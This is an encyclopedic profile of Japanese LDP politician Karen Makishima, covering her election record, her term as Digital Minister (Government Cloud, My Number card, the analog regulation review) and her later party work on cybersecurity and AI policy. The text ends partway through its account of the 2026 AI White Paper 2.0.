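# Karen Makishima: Political Career and Role in Japan's Digital and AI Policy

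## Who is Karen Makishima, and how did she reach the cabinet?

Karen Makishima (牧島かれん, born 1 November 1976) is a Japanese politician from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). She has represented Kanagawa's 17th district, south-west of Tokyo, in the House of Representatives since December 2012. She became more widely known as Japan's second Digital Minister, a cabinet post she held from 4 October 2021 to 10 August 2022. The minister heads the Digital Agency, which the government set up on 1 September 2021 to digitalise public administration. Since leaving the post, she has worked on the LDP's digital and AI policy.

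Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two chambers. The lower chamber, the 465-seat House of Representatives, is more powerful because its decision prevails if the two disagree over the choice of prime minister or the budget. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has led most Japanese governments since 1955. In a lower house election, each voter casts one vote for a candidate in a single-member district and another for a party. The candidate with the most votes wins the district, even without a majority. Parties win further seats in proportion to their share of the party vote in each large regional block. A candidate may stand in both contests, so someone who loses a district can still enter the Diet through the party's list.

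The prime minister picks the cabinet, mostly from the governing party's members of the Diet, and seniority matters a great deal in the LDP. New members start on committees and in deputy posts at party headquarters. They often then serve as parliamentary vice-minister, the most junior of the three ranks that politicians hold in a ministry, and may go on to lead a party division. A first cabinet post has usually come around the fifth term, but Makishima got hers in her third.

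### Studying American politics

Makishima studied social sciences at International Christian University (ICU), a liberal arts university in Tokyo, and graduated in March 2000. She then moved to the United States to deepen her study of democracy, according to *Who is MAKISHIMA Karen?*, the profile on her website. She earned a master's degree at George Washington University's Graduate School of Political Management, in Washington, and completed the Women's Campaign School at Yale University, a short training course for women who want to run for office or work on campaigns. The Yale course does not lead to a degree, although some of her biographies list it alongside her degrees.

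Students of political management learn how to run a campaign, a more practical subject than the political scientist's question of why voters behave as they do. *Political Management Master's Degree*, a current course description from George Washington University, lists subjects including campaign strategy, opposition research, fundraising and budgeting, grassroots engagement, crisis management and digital strategy. The syllabus in 2000 must have been different, especially in digital strategy, but the school trained people for the same kind of work.

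Makishima dates her master's degree to March 2001, a year after she left ICU. That date may be approximate, because March is when the Japanese academic year ends and American universities seldom confer degrees then. WorldPride Amsterdam's *Speaker*, a biography for a 2026 conference, confirms a master's in political management but gives no date. The biography in Stanford APARC's *Digitally Transforming Japan* (2022), the announcement of a talk she gave at Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, does the same, though it names only the university.

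In *President's Gachon . Mrs.Karen Makishima* (2025), an interview she gave to the university iU while she was minister, Makishima recalled being in Washington during the 2000 presidential election and the Florida recount. She was also very close to the Pentagon when it was attacked on 11 September 2001. She said that seeing the crisis as a Japanese citizen made her think about how Japan could withstand one, and she called the day a big turning point in her decision to enter politics. Her website carries a similar account.

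She gave both versions long after the event, when she was already a politician, and the chronology complicates them a little. If her own dates are right, she had finished a degree in campaigning and a course for women candidates before September 2001. She also knew politics through her father, who had stood for the upper house in 1998 and had worked as an assistant to Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister in April 2001. The attacks may well have convinced her to pursue a political career, but she had almost certainly considered one before.

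Before running for office, she coordinated documentary programmes at the Washington office of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, according to Stanford APARC. She then returned to ICU for a doctorate, which she completed in June 2008. Makishima describes it as a PhD in public administration, while *A Digital Future for Japanese Government* (2022), an interview with her by the political scientist Harukata Takenaka, lists it as political science and public administration. Her dissertation examined rhetorical leadership in American politics, or how politicians lead by what they say in public. She also taught American politics at universities.

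Her supervisor was Takashi Nishio, a scholar of public administration who had also guided her earlier thesis at ICU. In February 2022 she returned as minister to speak to his class. International Christian University's *Guest Lecture by Ms. Karen Makishima, Minister for Digital* (2022) reports that she told some 115 students that her research had seemed ironic during her first election, which she lost, but had since helped her greatly as a minister. Public administration is the study of how government offices organise themselves and make decisions, and a Digital Minister's job was mostly to change both.

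### Winning and holding Kanagawa's 17th district

The district covers the west of Kanagawa Prefecture, including the city of Odawara and the hot spring towns of Hakone and Yugawara. Yohei Kono, a former LDP president, had won it at every election since its creation, most recently in 2005 with over 60 per cent of the vote. He did not stand in 2009, and Makishima replaced him as the party's candidate. She was 32 and had held her doctorate for a year. She had also published a book, *Seiji wa "uta" ni naru* ("Politics becomes song"). According to Stanford APARC, it topped Amazon's sales list for diplomacy and international relations on 28 July 2009, a month before the vote, though a one-day ranking in a small category is weak evidence of how many people read it.

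The Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) swept the LDP out of government that August, and its candidate, Yosuke Kamiyama, took the LDP's seat in the district, beating Makishima by almost 34,000 votes. Her 105,806 votes were respectable for a newcomer, but the LDP's share in the district fell from 61 to 36 per cent. She did not win a seat through the party list either, and spent the next three years and three months preparing to run again.

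Makishima won in December 2012, when the LDP returned to power. She received fewer votes than in her earlier defeat, but turnout had dropped by nine points and the opposition had splintered. Four other candidates split the rest of the vote, so 38.8 per cent was enough to win. The runner-up was Yoshiyuki Inoue of Your Party, a small party that favoured cutting back the bureaucracy, and Kamiyama, the sitting member, came third. Makishima has won every election since.

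| Election | Makishima's votes | Share | Nearest rival | Rival's votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (lost) | 105,806 | 36.2% | Yosuke Kamiyama, DPJ | 139,678 | −33,872 |
| 2012 | 98,019 | 38.8% | Yoshiyuki Inoue, Your Party | 54,337 | 43,682 |
| 2014 | 118,537 | 53.4% | Yosuke Kamiyama, DPJ | 79,788 | 38,749 |
| 2017 | 117,003 | 51.3% | Yosuke Kamiyama, Party of Hope | 83,407 | 33,596 |
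| 2021 | 131,284 | 55.3% | Yosuke Kamiyama, Constitutional Democratic Party | 89,837 | 41,447 |
| 2024 | 115,235 | 50.9% | Naomi Sasaki, Constitutional Democratic Party | 111,061 | 4,174 |
| 2026 | 106,966 | 48.4% | Naomi Sasaki, Centrist Reform Alliance | 68,358 | 38,608 |

Her best election result came on 31 October 2021, four weeks after she joined the cabinet. At the next election, in 2024, she was the only woman the LDP ran in Kanagawa, and she kept her seat by 4,174 votes as the party and its coalition partner lost their majority. Her margin was narrow partly because her own vote fell by 16,000, and partly because the Communist Party, which had won 16,202 votes in 2021, ran no candidate, leaving the whole opposition vote to Naomi Sasaki.

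In 2026 Makishima's vote fell by another 8,000, but she won by more than 38,000 because a third candidate, Taichi Nakamura of the Democratic Party for the People, took a fifth of the total. Her two opponents together received more votes than she did, so the wide margin makes the seat look safer than it is.

Makishima's English profile mistakenly lists the 2024 election under October 2023. The official tally, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *衆議院議員総選挙・最高裁判所裁判官国民審査結果調* (2024), dates the vote to 27 October 2024. The ministry's tally of the same title (2026) dates the election that began her sixth and current term to 8 February 2026.

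### From local member to head of the Youth Division

In the summer of 2015, during her first years in the Diet, Makishima (2015) sent her constituents a newsletter listing her many positions, none of which concerned digital policy. She sat on the lower house committees for financial affairs and the running of the chamber, and on the special committee on North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens. In the party, she was a deputy director of the youth, international and public relations bureaus. She also helped run groups of Diet members on hot springs, population decline, LGBT issues and the plastering trade.

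The newsletter does show the ordinary work of a member from a rural and tourist district. Volcanic activity at Owakudani, in Hakone, was frightening visitors away that year. Makishima went with the prefectural governor and local mayors to petition the government, and met several ministers, including Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary. The government relaxed its rules on employment subsidies for the area and opened a lending scheme for small businesses, as local people had asked. She had obtained a trapping licence the year before, after hearing complaints about damage by wild animals and seeing that local hunters were ageing.

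In May 2015 Makishima led the host delegation when Japan held a conference of young parliamentarians for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of national parliaments. The delegation received 239 guests from 70 countries and international bodies. As secretary-general of another group of members of parliament, she also visited a school for Syrian refugee children that the group had built with crowdfunded money.

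In October 2015, during her second term, Makishima took her first government post, as parliamentary vice-minister in the Cabinet Office under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. The Cabinet Office handles matters that cut across ministries, and she lists her responsibilities there as regional revitalisation, finance and disaster management. In April 2016, strong earthquakes struck Kumamoto, in south-west Japan. By her own account, she headed the government's local response headquarters, set up near the disaster to deal directly with the prefecture and its towns. She later qualified as a disaster prevention specialist to put the experience to use. She left the Cabinet Office in August 2016.

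Four years later, on 29 September 2020, the LDP's General Council, which approves senior party appointments, made her director of the Youth Division. She had earlier been a deputy there, and at 43 she became the first woman to lead it. The division organises the party's younger members, so its director has a reason to meet them all over the country and a public profile that few third-term lawmakers have. Jiji Press' *Makishima 1st Woman to Lead LDP's Youth Unit* (2020) described the post as an important step up the ladder for young politicians. Noboru Takeshita, Taro Aso and Shinzo Abe all held it before they became prime minister, though other directors rose no further.

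Makishima told reporters that day that she hoped her appointment would draw young women and female students into the division's activities. Jiji Press reported that she also named "diversity in politics" and the digitalisation of administrative work in central and regional government as aims.

The second aim was well timed, because Suga had become prime minister two weeks earlier, promising a new agency for digital affairs. The pandemic had embarrassed the government, which took months to pay every resident 100,000 yen because so much of the process ran on paper and on computer systems that did not connect. In her lecture at ICU, Makishima said that she had written the proposal for the Digital Agency herself, and that it called for one minister to take charge of digitalisation, administrative reform and regulatory reform together. The reasoning was that new software achieves little if the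 rules still require a paper form and offices still organise their work around it.

Makishima's share of the credit for the agency is harder to establish. In *Spearheading the Digital Revolution*, a profile from her time as minister, the journalist Matthew Bishop credits her with a leading role in drawing up the digital strategy under Suga, but he relied largely on a conversation with her. Suga assigned Takuya Hirai to prepare the agency, and Hirai became its first minister. The safest reading is that she was one of several party members who pressed for the agency, and that she had argued early for joining the three jobs.

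Suga resigned after a year, and his successor, Fumio Kishida, formed a cabinet on 4 October 2021. Newcomers held 13 of its 20 posts, according to *New Prime Minister Kishida Fumio Names a Cabinet with Many Fresh Faces*. It included three women, and Makishima, at 44, was its youngest member. She belongs to Shikokai, Taro Aso's faction, which may have helped her, because LDP leaders have customarily shared out cabinet posts among the factions. Kishida gave her digital policy, which Hirai had run under Suga, as well as administrative and regulatory reform, which Taro Kono, the son of her predecessor in the 17th district, had handled.

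## What did she do as Digital Minister?

Makishima took over the Digital Agency when it was 33 days old and led it for ten months. Kishida kept her in the post when he formed his second cabinet on 10 November 2021, after the general election. Taro Kono succeeded her in the reshuffle of 10 August 2022. Her main work was to staff the agency, start the Government Cloud, spread the My Number card and review the rules that kept public offices on paper. The first three were already under way when she arrived. The review was more her own initiative, though her successors carried out most of it.

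### What she inherited

Japan announced its first digital government programme in 2001. Bishop notes that in 2020 the OECD still ranked it 33rd of 34 countries for people's use of online government services, with fewer than one in ten Japanese using them. Makishima told him that nearly two decades of effort had "been almost ineffective". She said that during the pandemic each ministry had handled its own part of the emergency without sharing data.

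In May 2021 the Diet passed six laws to change this, according to a February 2022 lecture by Taro Yamada, Makishima's parliamentary vice-minister. One law set up the Digital Agency. Others provided for residents to register a bank account for public payments and for local governments to adopt standard computer systems. Much of her agenda was therefore already law when she took office.

Makishima took over the Digital Agency from Takuya Hirai, who had spent a year preparing it and then 33 days as its minister. At the handover, he recalled starting with neither an organisation nor a law, according to the agency's *The Minister for Digital Transformation Retirement Ceremony and Inauguration Ceremony were held* (2021). He left her a staff, a mission and two slogans, "Government as a Startup" and "Government as a Service". He had also convened a digital policy council of the whole cabinet, which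 first met on 6 September 2021, according to its minutes. Makishima, who had worked under him on the party's digital committee, called him the father of the agency.

The agency described itself as the "command tower" of digital policy, but its powers over other ministries were mostly indirect. The prime minister formally heads it, and the minister assists him and directs its work, as Yamada explained in slides from January 2022. The government was moving the cost of national information systems to the agency, which let its staff see what other ministries were running and advise them. If a ministry fell badly behind, the minister could issue a formal recommendation. In the second part of her interview with Harukata Takenaka, *Japan's Digital Minister Makishima Karen* (2022), Makishima said she had never done so as of June 2022, though she thought the power itself sent a strong message.

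*Digitally Transforming Japan* (2022), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, lists Makishima's responsibilities as digital policy, administrative reform, regulatory reform and the government's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters. She had argued in the party for combining the first three. Administrative reform included how ministries evaluated their own policies. Cybersecurity affected the government's systems, including a new "zero trust" network, which checks each user and device instead of trusting everything inside the network.

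Makishima's combined responsibilities did not include the civil service system, which another minister ran, so she had to ask for changes to hiring rules. In April 2022 her agency sent a list of requests to the National Personnel Authority, which oversees civil servants' pay and conditions. Its president, Yuko Kawamoto, replied that ministries could already do some of what Makishima wanted, such as setting pay to reflect experience in a company. Kawamoto admitted that they had not known this, partly because the Authority had explained its rules poorly. Kishida later gave Kono responsibility for the civil service system as well.

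### Building the agency

The agency opened with just over 600 people. By June 2022 it had about 700, some 250 of them from private companies. Bishop reports that its first 50 expert posts had drawn 20 times as many applicants. One attraction was that recruits could work two or three days a week and keep their existing jobs. The arrangement was controversial because an engineer might influence a contract that their own company wanted. The agency brought in strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this.

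Civil servants and engineers did not always understand each other. "Sometimes we do not share the same technical words," Makishima told Bishop. She held meetings of the whole staff and encouraged the polite language customary in government offices. Only 35 per cent of staff came into the office. She later compared herself to a company's chief executive and her deputy, Fumiaki Kobayashi, to the chief operating officer who had shaped the organisation and its culture.

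The agency's staffing drew the most criticism while Makishima was minister. Its top official, the management scholar Yoko Ishikura, resigned in April 2022 after about eight months, officially for health reasons. Some media also reported that ten private-sector staff had quit at once. Makishima told Takenaka in *A Digital Future for Japanese Government* that Ishikura had meant to set up the organisation and then hand over to someone from inside the agency, as happened when the chief design officer, Takashi Asanuma, succeeded her. She said the other staff had left because their contracts ended in March, at the close of the fiscal year.

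Her reply may well explain the departures, but it does not refute the reports that staff were unhappy. She conceded to Bishop that engagement had been "relatively worse" in a survey three months after the launch, but said it had since improved. The Digital Agency's *Report on Activities in the First Year of Digital Agency* (2022) also describes rising satisfaction, although the agency has an obvious interest in reporting this.

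### The Government Cloud

Japan's 1,741 municipalities had each bought their own computer systems, often to do the same work as their neighbours'. The Government Cloud is meant to end this duplication. The Digital Agency selects cloud providers, software suppliers put standard applications on those clouds, and each municipality chooses which applications to use. Makishima argued that municipalities could then spend the savings on services for residents.

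On 26 October 2021, three weeks into her term, she announced that Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud would be the first providers of the government cloud. Eight municipalities or groups of them, including the cities of Kobe and Kurashiki, would test the move to it, according to the Digital Agency's record of her press conference that day. The target was to move 17 core systems by March 2026, the end of fiscal 2025. ITPro's *AWS and Google win Japanese government cloud contract* reported that both companies had met around 350 requirements on security, legal issues and data management. The agency had probably drawn up most of these before she arrived. W.Media's *AWS & Google to roll out Government cloud computing projects in Japan* (2021) put the budget to March 2022 at about 2 billion yen, or $17 million.

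Critics objected that no Japanese company had won a contract, and saw a risk to economic security. Makishima answered that the rules were fair, that the agency wanted several providers, and that it should judge technical ability without regard to nationality. This is a good defence of the selection, but a weaker answer to the longer-term concern about how far a government should depend on foreign companies, however capable, for its basic records.

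By June 2022 the number of core systems had grown to 20, and Makishima hoped that every local government would be using the cloud by 2025. Progress was slower, and the Digital Agency's *Interim Report on Government Cloud Upfront Project* shows that the tests that began in her term continued into fiscal 2024. The agency's *5 Years of the Digital Agency* (2026), published after the March 2026 target had passed, still describes the standardisation of local systems as under way.

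### The My Number card

The My Number card is an identity card with a chip, linked to each resident's personal number and used for online public services. Makishima called it a passport to the digital society, but she controlled only part of the scheme. The Digital Agency ran the number system and the registration of bank accounts, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications managed the card itself, and the health ministry was responsible for card readers in hospitals.

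The government had issued 47.61 million cards by 1 September 2021, a month before she took office. The agency's first-year report records another 10.59 million over the next twelve months, which roughly match her term. This brought the total to about 58 million and raised coverage from around 38 to 46 per cent of the population, still far short of the government's aim of a card for nearly everyone by March 2023.

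Makishima tried to speed up the slow take-up of My Number cards with a campaign that paid people in shopping points. On 30 June 2022 the government began offering 7,500 yen in points for using the card as health insurance identification and 7,500 yen for registering a bank account. People who had not yet claimed points for getting a card could receive another 5,000 yen, for a maximum of 20,000 yen. She left office six weeks after these offers began. Residents held about 86 million cards by May 2023 and 104.18 million by the end of July 2026. Her campaign probably contributed to the increase up to May 2023, but most of the growth came under her successors.

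Registering bank accounts was meant to prevent a repeat of the slow pandemic payments. Registration through the government's online portal opened in March 2022, and Makishima announced it at a press conference on the 29th. Registration solved only part of the problem. Soichiro Takashima, the mayor of Fukuoka, said that his city had offered benefits to about 110,000 households in the previous fiscal year and only one had declined. Even so, the city had to print and post a form to each household and wait for its return to confirm that people wanted the money.

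On 3 June 2022 Yasufumi Kanemaru, a software executive and government adviser who had raised the subject repeatedly, told Kishida and Makishima that the My Number system was full of problems. He warned that unless they rebuilt it, it could obstruct other reforms, including the merger with health insurance cards. Makishima did not address this in her closing remarks at the meeting. Four weeks later she told Takenaka that Japan would eventually not need to issue separate insurance cards. By 2026, over 90 million people had registered their My Number cards for health insurance.

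Two smaller projects were completed while she was minister. The Digital Agency released a smartphone app for vaccination certificates on 20 December 2021. A bill to let people pay national fees and other charges electronically went to the Diet in February 2022, according to the agency's *Press Room*, and became law on 27 April.

### The review of analog regulations

Analog regulations are rules that require paper, physical presence or inspection by eye where digital means would do. Suga's government had planned in December 2020 to remove them. Makishima's contribution was to run a review of all national rules at once, through the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee, a group of ministers, business leaders and academics. Kishida chaired it, with Makishima as one of two vice-chairs, and it first met on 16 November 2021, according to its minutes.

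On 22 December 2021, at the committee's second meeting, Makishima presented five principles to test rules against. The first was that people should be able to complete a procedure digitally from start to finish, with machines doing the work where possible. The others called for flexible regulation, cooperation with companies, systems that exchange data, and shared infrastructure. The review covered about 40,000 documents, of which some 10,000 were laws, cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances, and the rest were official notices and circulars. Her team began with about 5,000 provisions in the laws and orders.

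Makishima explained the method in slides she presented on 30 March 2022. Officials had previously worked on a few dozen rules a year, usually after businesses complained. Her team instead sorted rules into seven types, such as visual inspection and in-person training, and then grouped the rules within each type by purpose. A visual inspection, for example, might be meant to check whether something meets a standard, survey conditions or monitor a site. A solution that worked for one rule could then be applied to others in the same group.

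The team also placed each provision in one of three phases. For visual inspection they work as follows:

1. The law tells a person to go and look, or leaves it unclear whether anything else is acceptable.
2. Cameras, drones or sensors may collect the information remotely, and a person assesses it.
3. AI or other software supports the assessment or carries it out.

River and dam maintenance is an example of the intended change. Japan has nearly 124,000 kilometres of managed river, which managers inspected mainly by eye, so the inspection rule was in phase 1. In phase 2, an engineer could check drone footage of an embankment from an office. Makishima's slides set phase 3 as the goal for rivers, with underwater robots, constant monitoring and image-analysis software. People would still inspect in person where only they could judge. The rule change allows river managers to use these methods,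 but they still have to buy the equipment and learn to rely on it.

On 3 June 2022, according to the committee's minutes, Makishima presented a plan to finish the work by June 2025. The government had decided what to do about some 4,000 of the 5,000 provisions and would settle the rest by the end of 2022. It had not yet amended most of them, and she described the result as a start, not a goal. She said Germany's digital minister had admired Japan's resolve, because Germany had thought checking existing laws as well as new ones was too large a task.

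Tomoko Namba, the founder of the internet company DeNA, welcomed the plan but warned that it would mean nothing if local officials kept asking people to bring documents to a counter. She also doubted that the Digital Agency had enough staff to check the legislation of every ministry.

The review grew after Makishima left. Weeks after taking over, Kono drew international attention by announcing that about 1,900 provisions required floppy disks or other physical media, as SoraNews24 (2022) reported. The problem was already on a list of business complaints in Makishima's March slides, but Kono made it the public face of the review. The agency eventually examined 12,205 provisions and found that 8,162 needed changing. The Digital Agency's progress report of December 2025 gives the results:

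| Type of rule | What it requires | Needed change | Changed by 30 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Someone looks in person | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | An inspector visits | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | Checks at fixed intervals | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Stationing | A qualified person stays on site or holds no other post | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| In-person training | People attend a course | 597 | 585 |
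| Written notices | A business or office displays a document | 865 | 780 |
| In-person viewing | People visit an office to read records | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Physical media | People submit or keep data on floppy disks and the like | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other business requests | Various | 43 | 39 |
| **Total** | | **8,162** | **8,017** |

Three months after the deadline, the government had changed 98 per cent of the provisions. Since autumn 2022 the agency has also checked new bills before they reach the Diet, as Makishima's plan proposed. In the main session of 2025 it found 140 relevant provisions and accepted only four that ruled out digital means. It accepted those four because inspectors had to be there in person to stop people hiding evidence.

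Practice has changed much less than the law, as Namba feared. By March 2025, only ten of Japan's 1,788 local governments had finished reviewing their own rules, and 58 per cent had not decided whether to start. Some told the agency that the people who do the work were not hearing about the national changes.

### Her aims and her remarks on AI

Makishima's best-known slogan, "no one left behind", came from Hirai's time. He had used it in *デジタル庁発足；「DX」から「デジ道」へ* (2021), an IPSJ Magazine column for the agency's launch. In her interview with the university iU, Makishima pointed out that the agency's Japanese version has one extra character. This changes the meaning from "the government leaves no one behind" to "no one is left behind", so citizens judge whether the agency has succeeded.

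In GovInsider's *Karen Makishima, Minister for Digital, Japan* (2021), she spoke of a "warm-hearted digital society", one that stays close to people who find technology difficult or cold. She thought older people could benefit too, saying that many could not remember the long names of their medicines and were glad that a doctor could look them up through the My Number card. She also planned a nationwide network of volunteers to teach people to use digital services. The Digital Agency employed two visually impaired people, and she mentioned a blind resident who had missed news about vaccination because the letter had no braille.

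Makishima treated AI mainly as a practical tool. She told GovInsider about an app under development that would turn sign language into text and speech, so that deaf, blind and hearing people could talk in the same meeting. In her March 2022 slides, she gave AI a larger role, in judging inspection images and easing labour shortages, and cited an estimate that its adoption by small and medium-sized companies could be worth 11 trillion yen. She also listed a complaint from businesses that some rules specified assessment methods so tightly that nobody could use AI. Bishop reports that she oversaw government policy on AI, the metaverse and "Web 3.0" with the ministries concerned. All this came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which changed what politicians in Japan and elsewhere meant by AI policy.

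At the handover on 17 August 2022, Makishima said that Hirai had dug the well and her team had ploughed the soil and planted seeds. Kono promised to build a house to her team's design, according to the Digital Agency's *Retirement Ceremony and Inauguration Ceremony for the Three Officers of Political Affairs* (2022). He largely followed that design in the regulation review.

On 7 November 2022, she again discussed the agency's role in Japan's digital transformation and the challenges ahead, this time with Kenji Kushida of Carnegie and the Stanford sociologist Kiyoteru Tsutsui in an online event that Carnegie held with Stanford's Japan Program. In its introduction to the event, Carnegie credited the agency with quickly launching the vaccination app and named wider use of the My Number system as one of the more ambitious goals still to be met.

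## What part has she played in digital and AI policy since 2022?

After leaving the cabinet in August 2022, Makishima returned to the LDP digital headquarters, which issues the party's digital and AI proposals. She became its secretary-general and led its work on cybersecurity. Other members, above all Masaaki Taira, led the work on AI, so she is less directly connected to the party's AI white papers than her title might suggest.

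### Her posts since leaving the cabinet

The career list on Makishima's website gives her re-elections after August 2022 but no posts. The LDP's officer lists name some of her later posts. *Digital Nippon 2023*, the annual proposals of the party's digital headquarters, dated 16 May 2023, lists her as the headquarters' secretary-general and as chair of its project team on digital security. A year later, she was still secretary-general and chaired the cybersecurity team, according to the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024). The dates below are those of the lists, so she may have taken up each post earlier.

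| Post | Date of record |
|---|---|
| Chair, LDP project team on digital security | 25 November 2022 |
| Secretary-general, LDP digital headquarters | 16 February 2023; 21 May 2024 |
| Chair, LDP project team on cybersecurity | 21 May 2024 |
| Deputy secretary-general, Cross-Party Parliamentary League on LGBTQ+ Issues | 2026 |
| Member, LDP project team on marriage equality | 2026 |

The secretary-general of the digital headquarters has much less power than the secretary-general of the LDP, who runs the party's daily affairs. In the 2023 list, Makishima ranked below Takuya Hirai, the head of the headquarters, and his deputies. Fumiaki Kobayashi, the executive director, and Taro Yamada, his deputy, ranked below her. Hirai had been the first Digital Minister, and Kobayashi and Yamada had served under Makishima in the ministry. Much of the Digital Agency's early political leadership was therefore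 running the party body that told the agency what to do next.

### How a party proposal becomes policy

The digital headquarters belongs to the LDP's Policy Research Council, which approves the party's policies. The headquarters has published a "Digital Nippon" paper every year since 2010. For the 2023 edition, it set up five project teams for the first time, on disaster response, AI, digital skills, digital security and web3 (online services built on blockchains).

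Each team begins with hearings. The disaster team, for example, met 11 times between October 2022 and March 2023. It questioned ministries, local governments, academics and the telephone company NTT, discussed a draft on 8 March, and approved its proposal a week later, leaving the final wording to the chair. The headquarters held 11 hearings of its own that spring, with guests including the city of Kobe, Fujitsu and Amazon Web Services. Outsiders may also help with the writing. The web3 team thanked a working group of lawyers and other specialists for helping to draft its 2024 paper.

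Once the Policy Research Council approves a proposal, party members take it to the prime minister or the ministers concerned. The government does not have to accept it, but it has good reason to listen because the LDP also examines government bills before they go to the Diet.

In 2022 the party objected that companies had to pay tax each year on paper gains in crypto tokens they had issued and still held. The government exempted those tokens in its tax reform for fiscal 2023, and the following year it exempted some tokens issued by other companies. The party also wanted a flat 20 per cent tax on individuals' crypto gains, instead of rates of up to 55 per cent, but had made no progress on this by May 2024.

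Members sometimes draft bills themselves. In 2020 they wrote one to create a register for paying emergency benefits quickly, but it did not pass. The party says the bill prepared the way for the government's 2021 law on registering bank accounts, which Makishima later put into effect as minister.

The public can see little of what happens between the hearings and the finished paper. Advisers to the party's reform headquarters, whom it called "reverse mentors", criticised this in *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*, their proposals on how the digital headquarters works. They praised its expert speakers and the way members debated regardless of seniority. But the party did not disclose who had spoken or what they had said, and it released hardly any of the papers. The advisers suggested partial disclosure that would still protect frank debate. The lack of disclosure also makes it hard to establish what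 individual members, including Makishima, contributed.

### Her work on cybersecurity

Makishima's role is clearest in cybersecurity, which the government made a top priority in its national security strategy of December 2022. Her team then looked at what digital policy could add, holding hearings with Japanese ministries and the authorities of other major countries. Its proposals formed part of *Digital Nippon 2023*.

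The team reasoned that cyberattacks now often come before physical ones, and that attackers pay little attention to national borders or to whether a network is public or private, so it wanted closer cooperation with other governments and with companies. It cited the Tokyo Olympics as a model, saying Japan had blocked 450 million attacks on the Games without serious disruption. It attributed this to the 20 years of experience built up by the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC), the government's coordinating body, which was about to become part of a larger organisation.

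The team wanted the Digital Agency to set standards and take a leading part in making public and private systems more resilient. It divided the work into layers:

- Physical systems, including how organisations manage and operate them.
- Software, including a "bill of materials" that lists a program's components, so that users can check whether a newly found flaw affects them.
- Data and people, including classified information and security clearances.
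- Content, including responses to disinformation.
- The governance of operations.
- International cooperation.

The team took a broad approach by treating disinformation as a security problem, since many disinformation attacks involve no break-in. But in its summary, the team did not say what the government should do about false content or who should decide what counted as false. It also set no budget or deadlines, so the summary is more useful as a guide to who is responsible for what than as a plan.

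Makishima's team continued its hearings in 2024. On 20 February, Masakazu Takamori of the company JNI spoke to the team about current risks to businesses and government. In its proposals that spring, the team called for "cyber resilience" against a threat it described as a constant state of emergency.

In May 2025 the Diet passed laws to strengthen Japan's response to cyberattacks, an effort the LDP says it led. Makishima's team had also argued for stronger defences, but the government had committed to them in its security strategy before the team published anything. By 2026 the party had a separate National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, which warned on 14 May that attackers were using AI to make their methods more sophisticated.

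### The AI white papers and the AI Act

Taira chaired the AI project team, and Akihisa Shiozaki was its executive director in January 2023. Takuo Komori had replaced Shiozaki by May 2024. Makishima was not an officer of the team in either year. Taira publishes the AI white papers on his website, but the profile on Makishima's website does not mention them.

The team began work soon after ChatGPT's release. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), in a draft dated 30 March 2023, declared that a new era of AI had begun and that Japan needed a new national strategy. The published summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), quotes Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor, who expected AI to affect almost all existing white-collar work. The team wanted Japan to build up its own capacity to develop AI, start pilot projects in government at once, and help companies retrain their staff.

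The team asked the government to use that year's G7 summit, which Japan was hosting, to help shape international rules. It also named three areas where Japan might need measures, including binding law: serious human rights violations, national security, and improper interference in the democratic process.

The government quickly set up an AI Strategy Council, secured more computing power and issued guidelines for businesses. It also led the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on shared principles for developers of advanced AI. The party later cited all four steps as evidence that its white papers had become policy. The timing suggests the papers had some influence, but the G7 process also depended on six other governments, and ChatGPT's success had made AI urgent for ministries regardless of what the party wrote.

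The second paper, in April 2024, set the aim of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". *Digital Nippon 2024*, the digital headquarters' summary of all the teams' work, called for investment in language models strong in Japanese, for more advanced researchers, and for guidelines to manage risks. It also warned against rules that would intimidate innovative companies.

Taira became Digital Minister in October 2024, with much the same responsibilities as Makishima had held, according to the Digital Agency. The Diet passed the AI Act in May 2025, while he was in office, though the Cabinet Office was in charge of the bill.

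The Act's main purpose is to encourage companies, researchers and public bodies to develop and use AI. It took full effect in September 2025 and created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. On 19 December that year, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 government staff have access to Gennai, an in-house AI service, from May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). Four days later, the government adopted its first AI Basic Plan, which sets out how to spread the use of AI but is not a regulatory code.

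The Act lets the government investigate when AI harms people's rights or interests, and issue guidance. It has no specific rules for the three areas the party singled out in 2023. The government has preferred to explain how existing laws apply to AI and to update its guidelines. *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes this approach.

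Guidance works only if companies cooperate. In 2026 the LDP proposed that the government study penalties for businesses that ignore its requests for information, the Miami Herald reported. The party also wanted firmer action against services that repeatedly produce material that infringes copyright, after foreign AI services generated images and videos resembling Japanese works. This would be a modest change, since the party did not ask for a new set of restrictions on AI.

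### AI White Paper 2.0

The party published its next major statement, *AI White Paper 2.0* (*AIホワイトペーパー2.0*), in Japanese and English on 19 May 2026. Taira chaired the subcommittee on AI and web3 that prepared it. The subcommittee focused mainly on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps without instructions for each one. It argued that Japan would have to redesign its institutions around them, and proposed three shifts in policy.

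**From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty".** Governments often use "sovereign AI" to mean a large general-purpose model built at home. The subcommittee thought this too narrow, because a country with its own model may still depend on others for chips, cloud services or electricity. It recommended securing independence in areas where an interruption would do the most harm, including defence, critical infrastructure and public administration, and using the best foreign technology in other areas.

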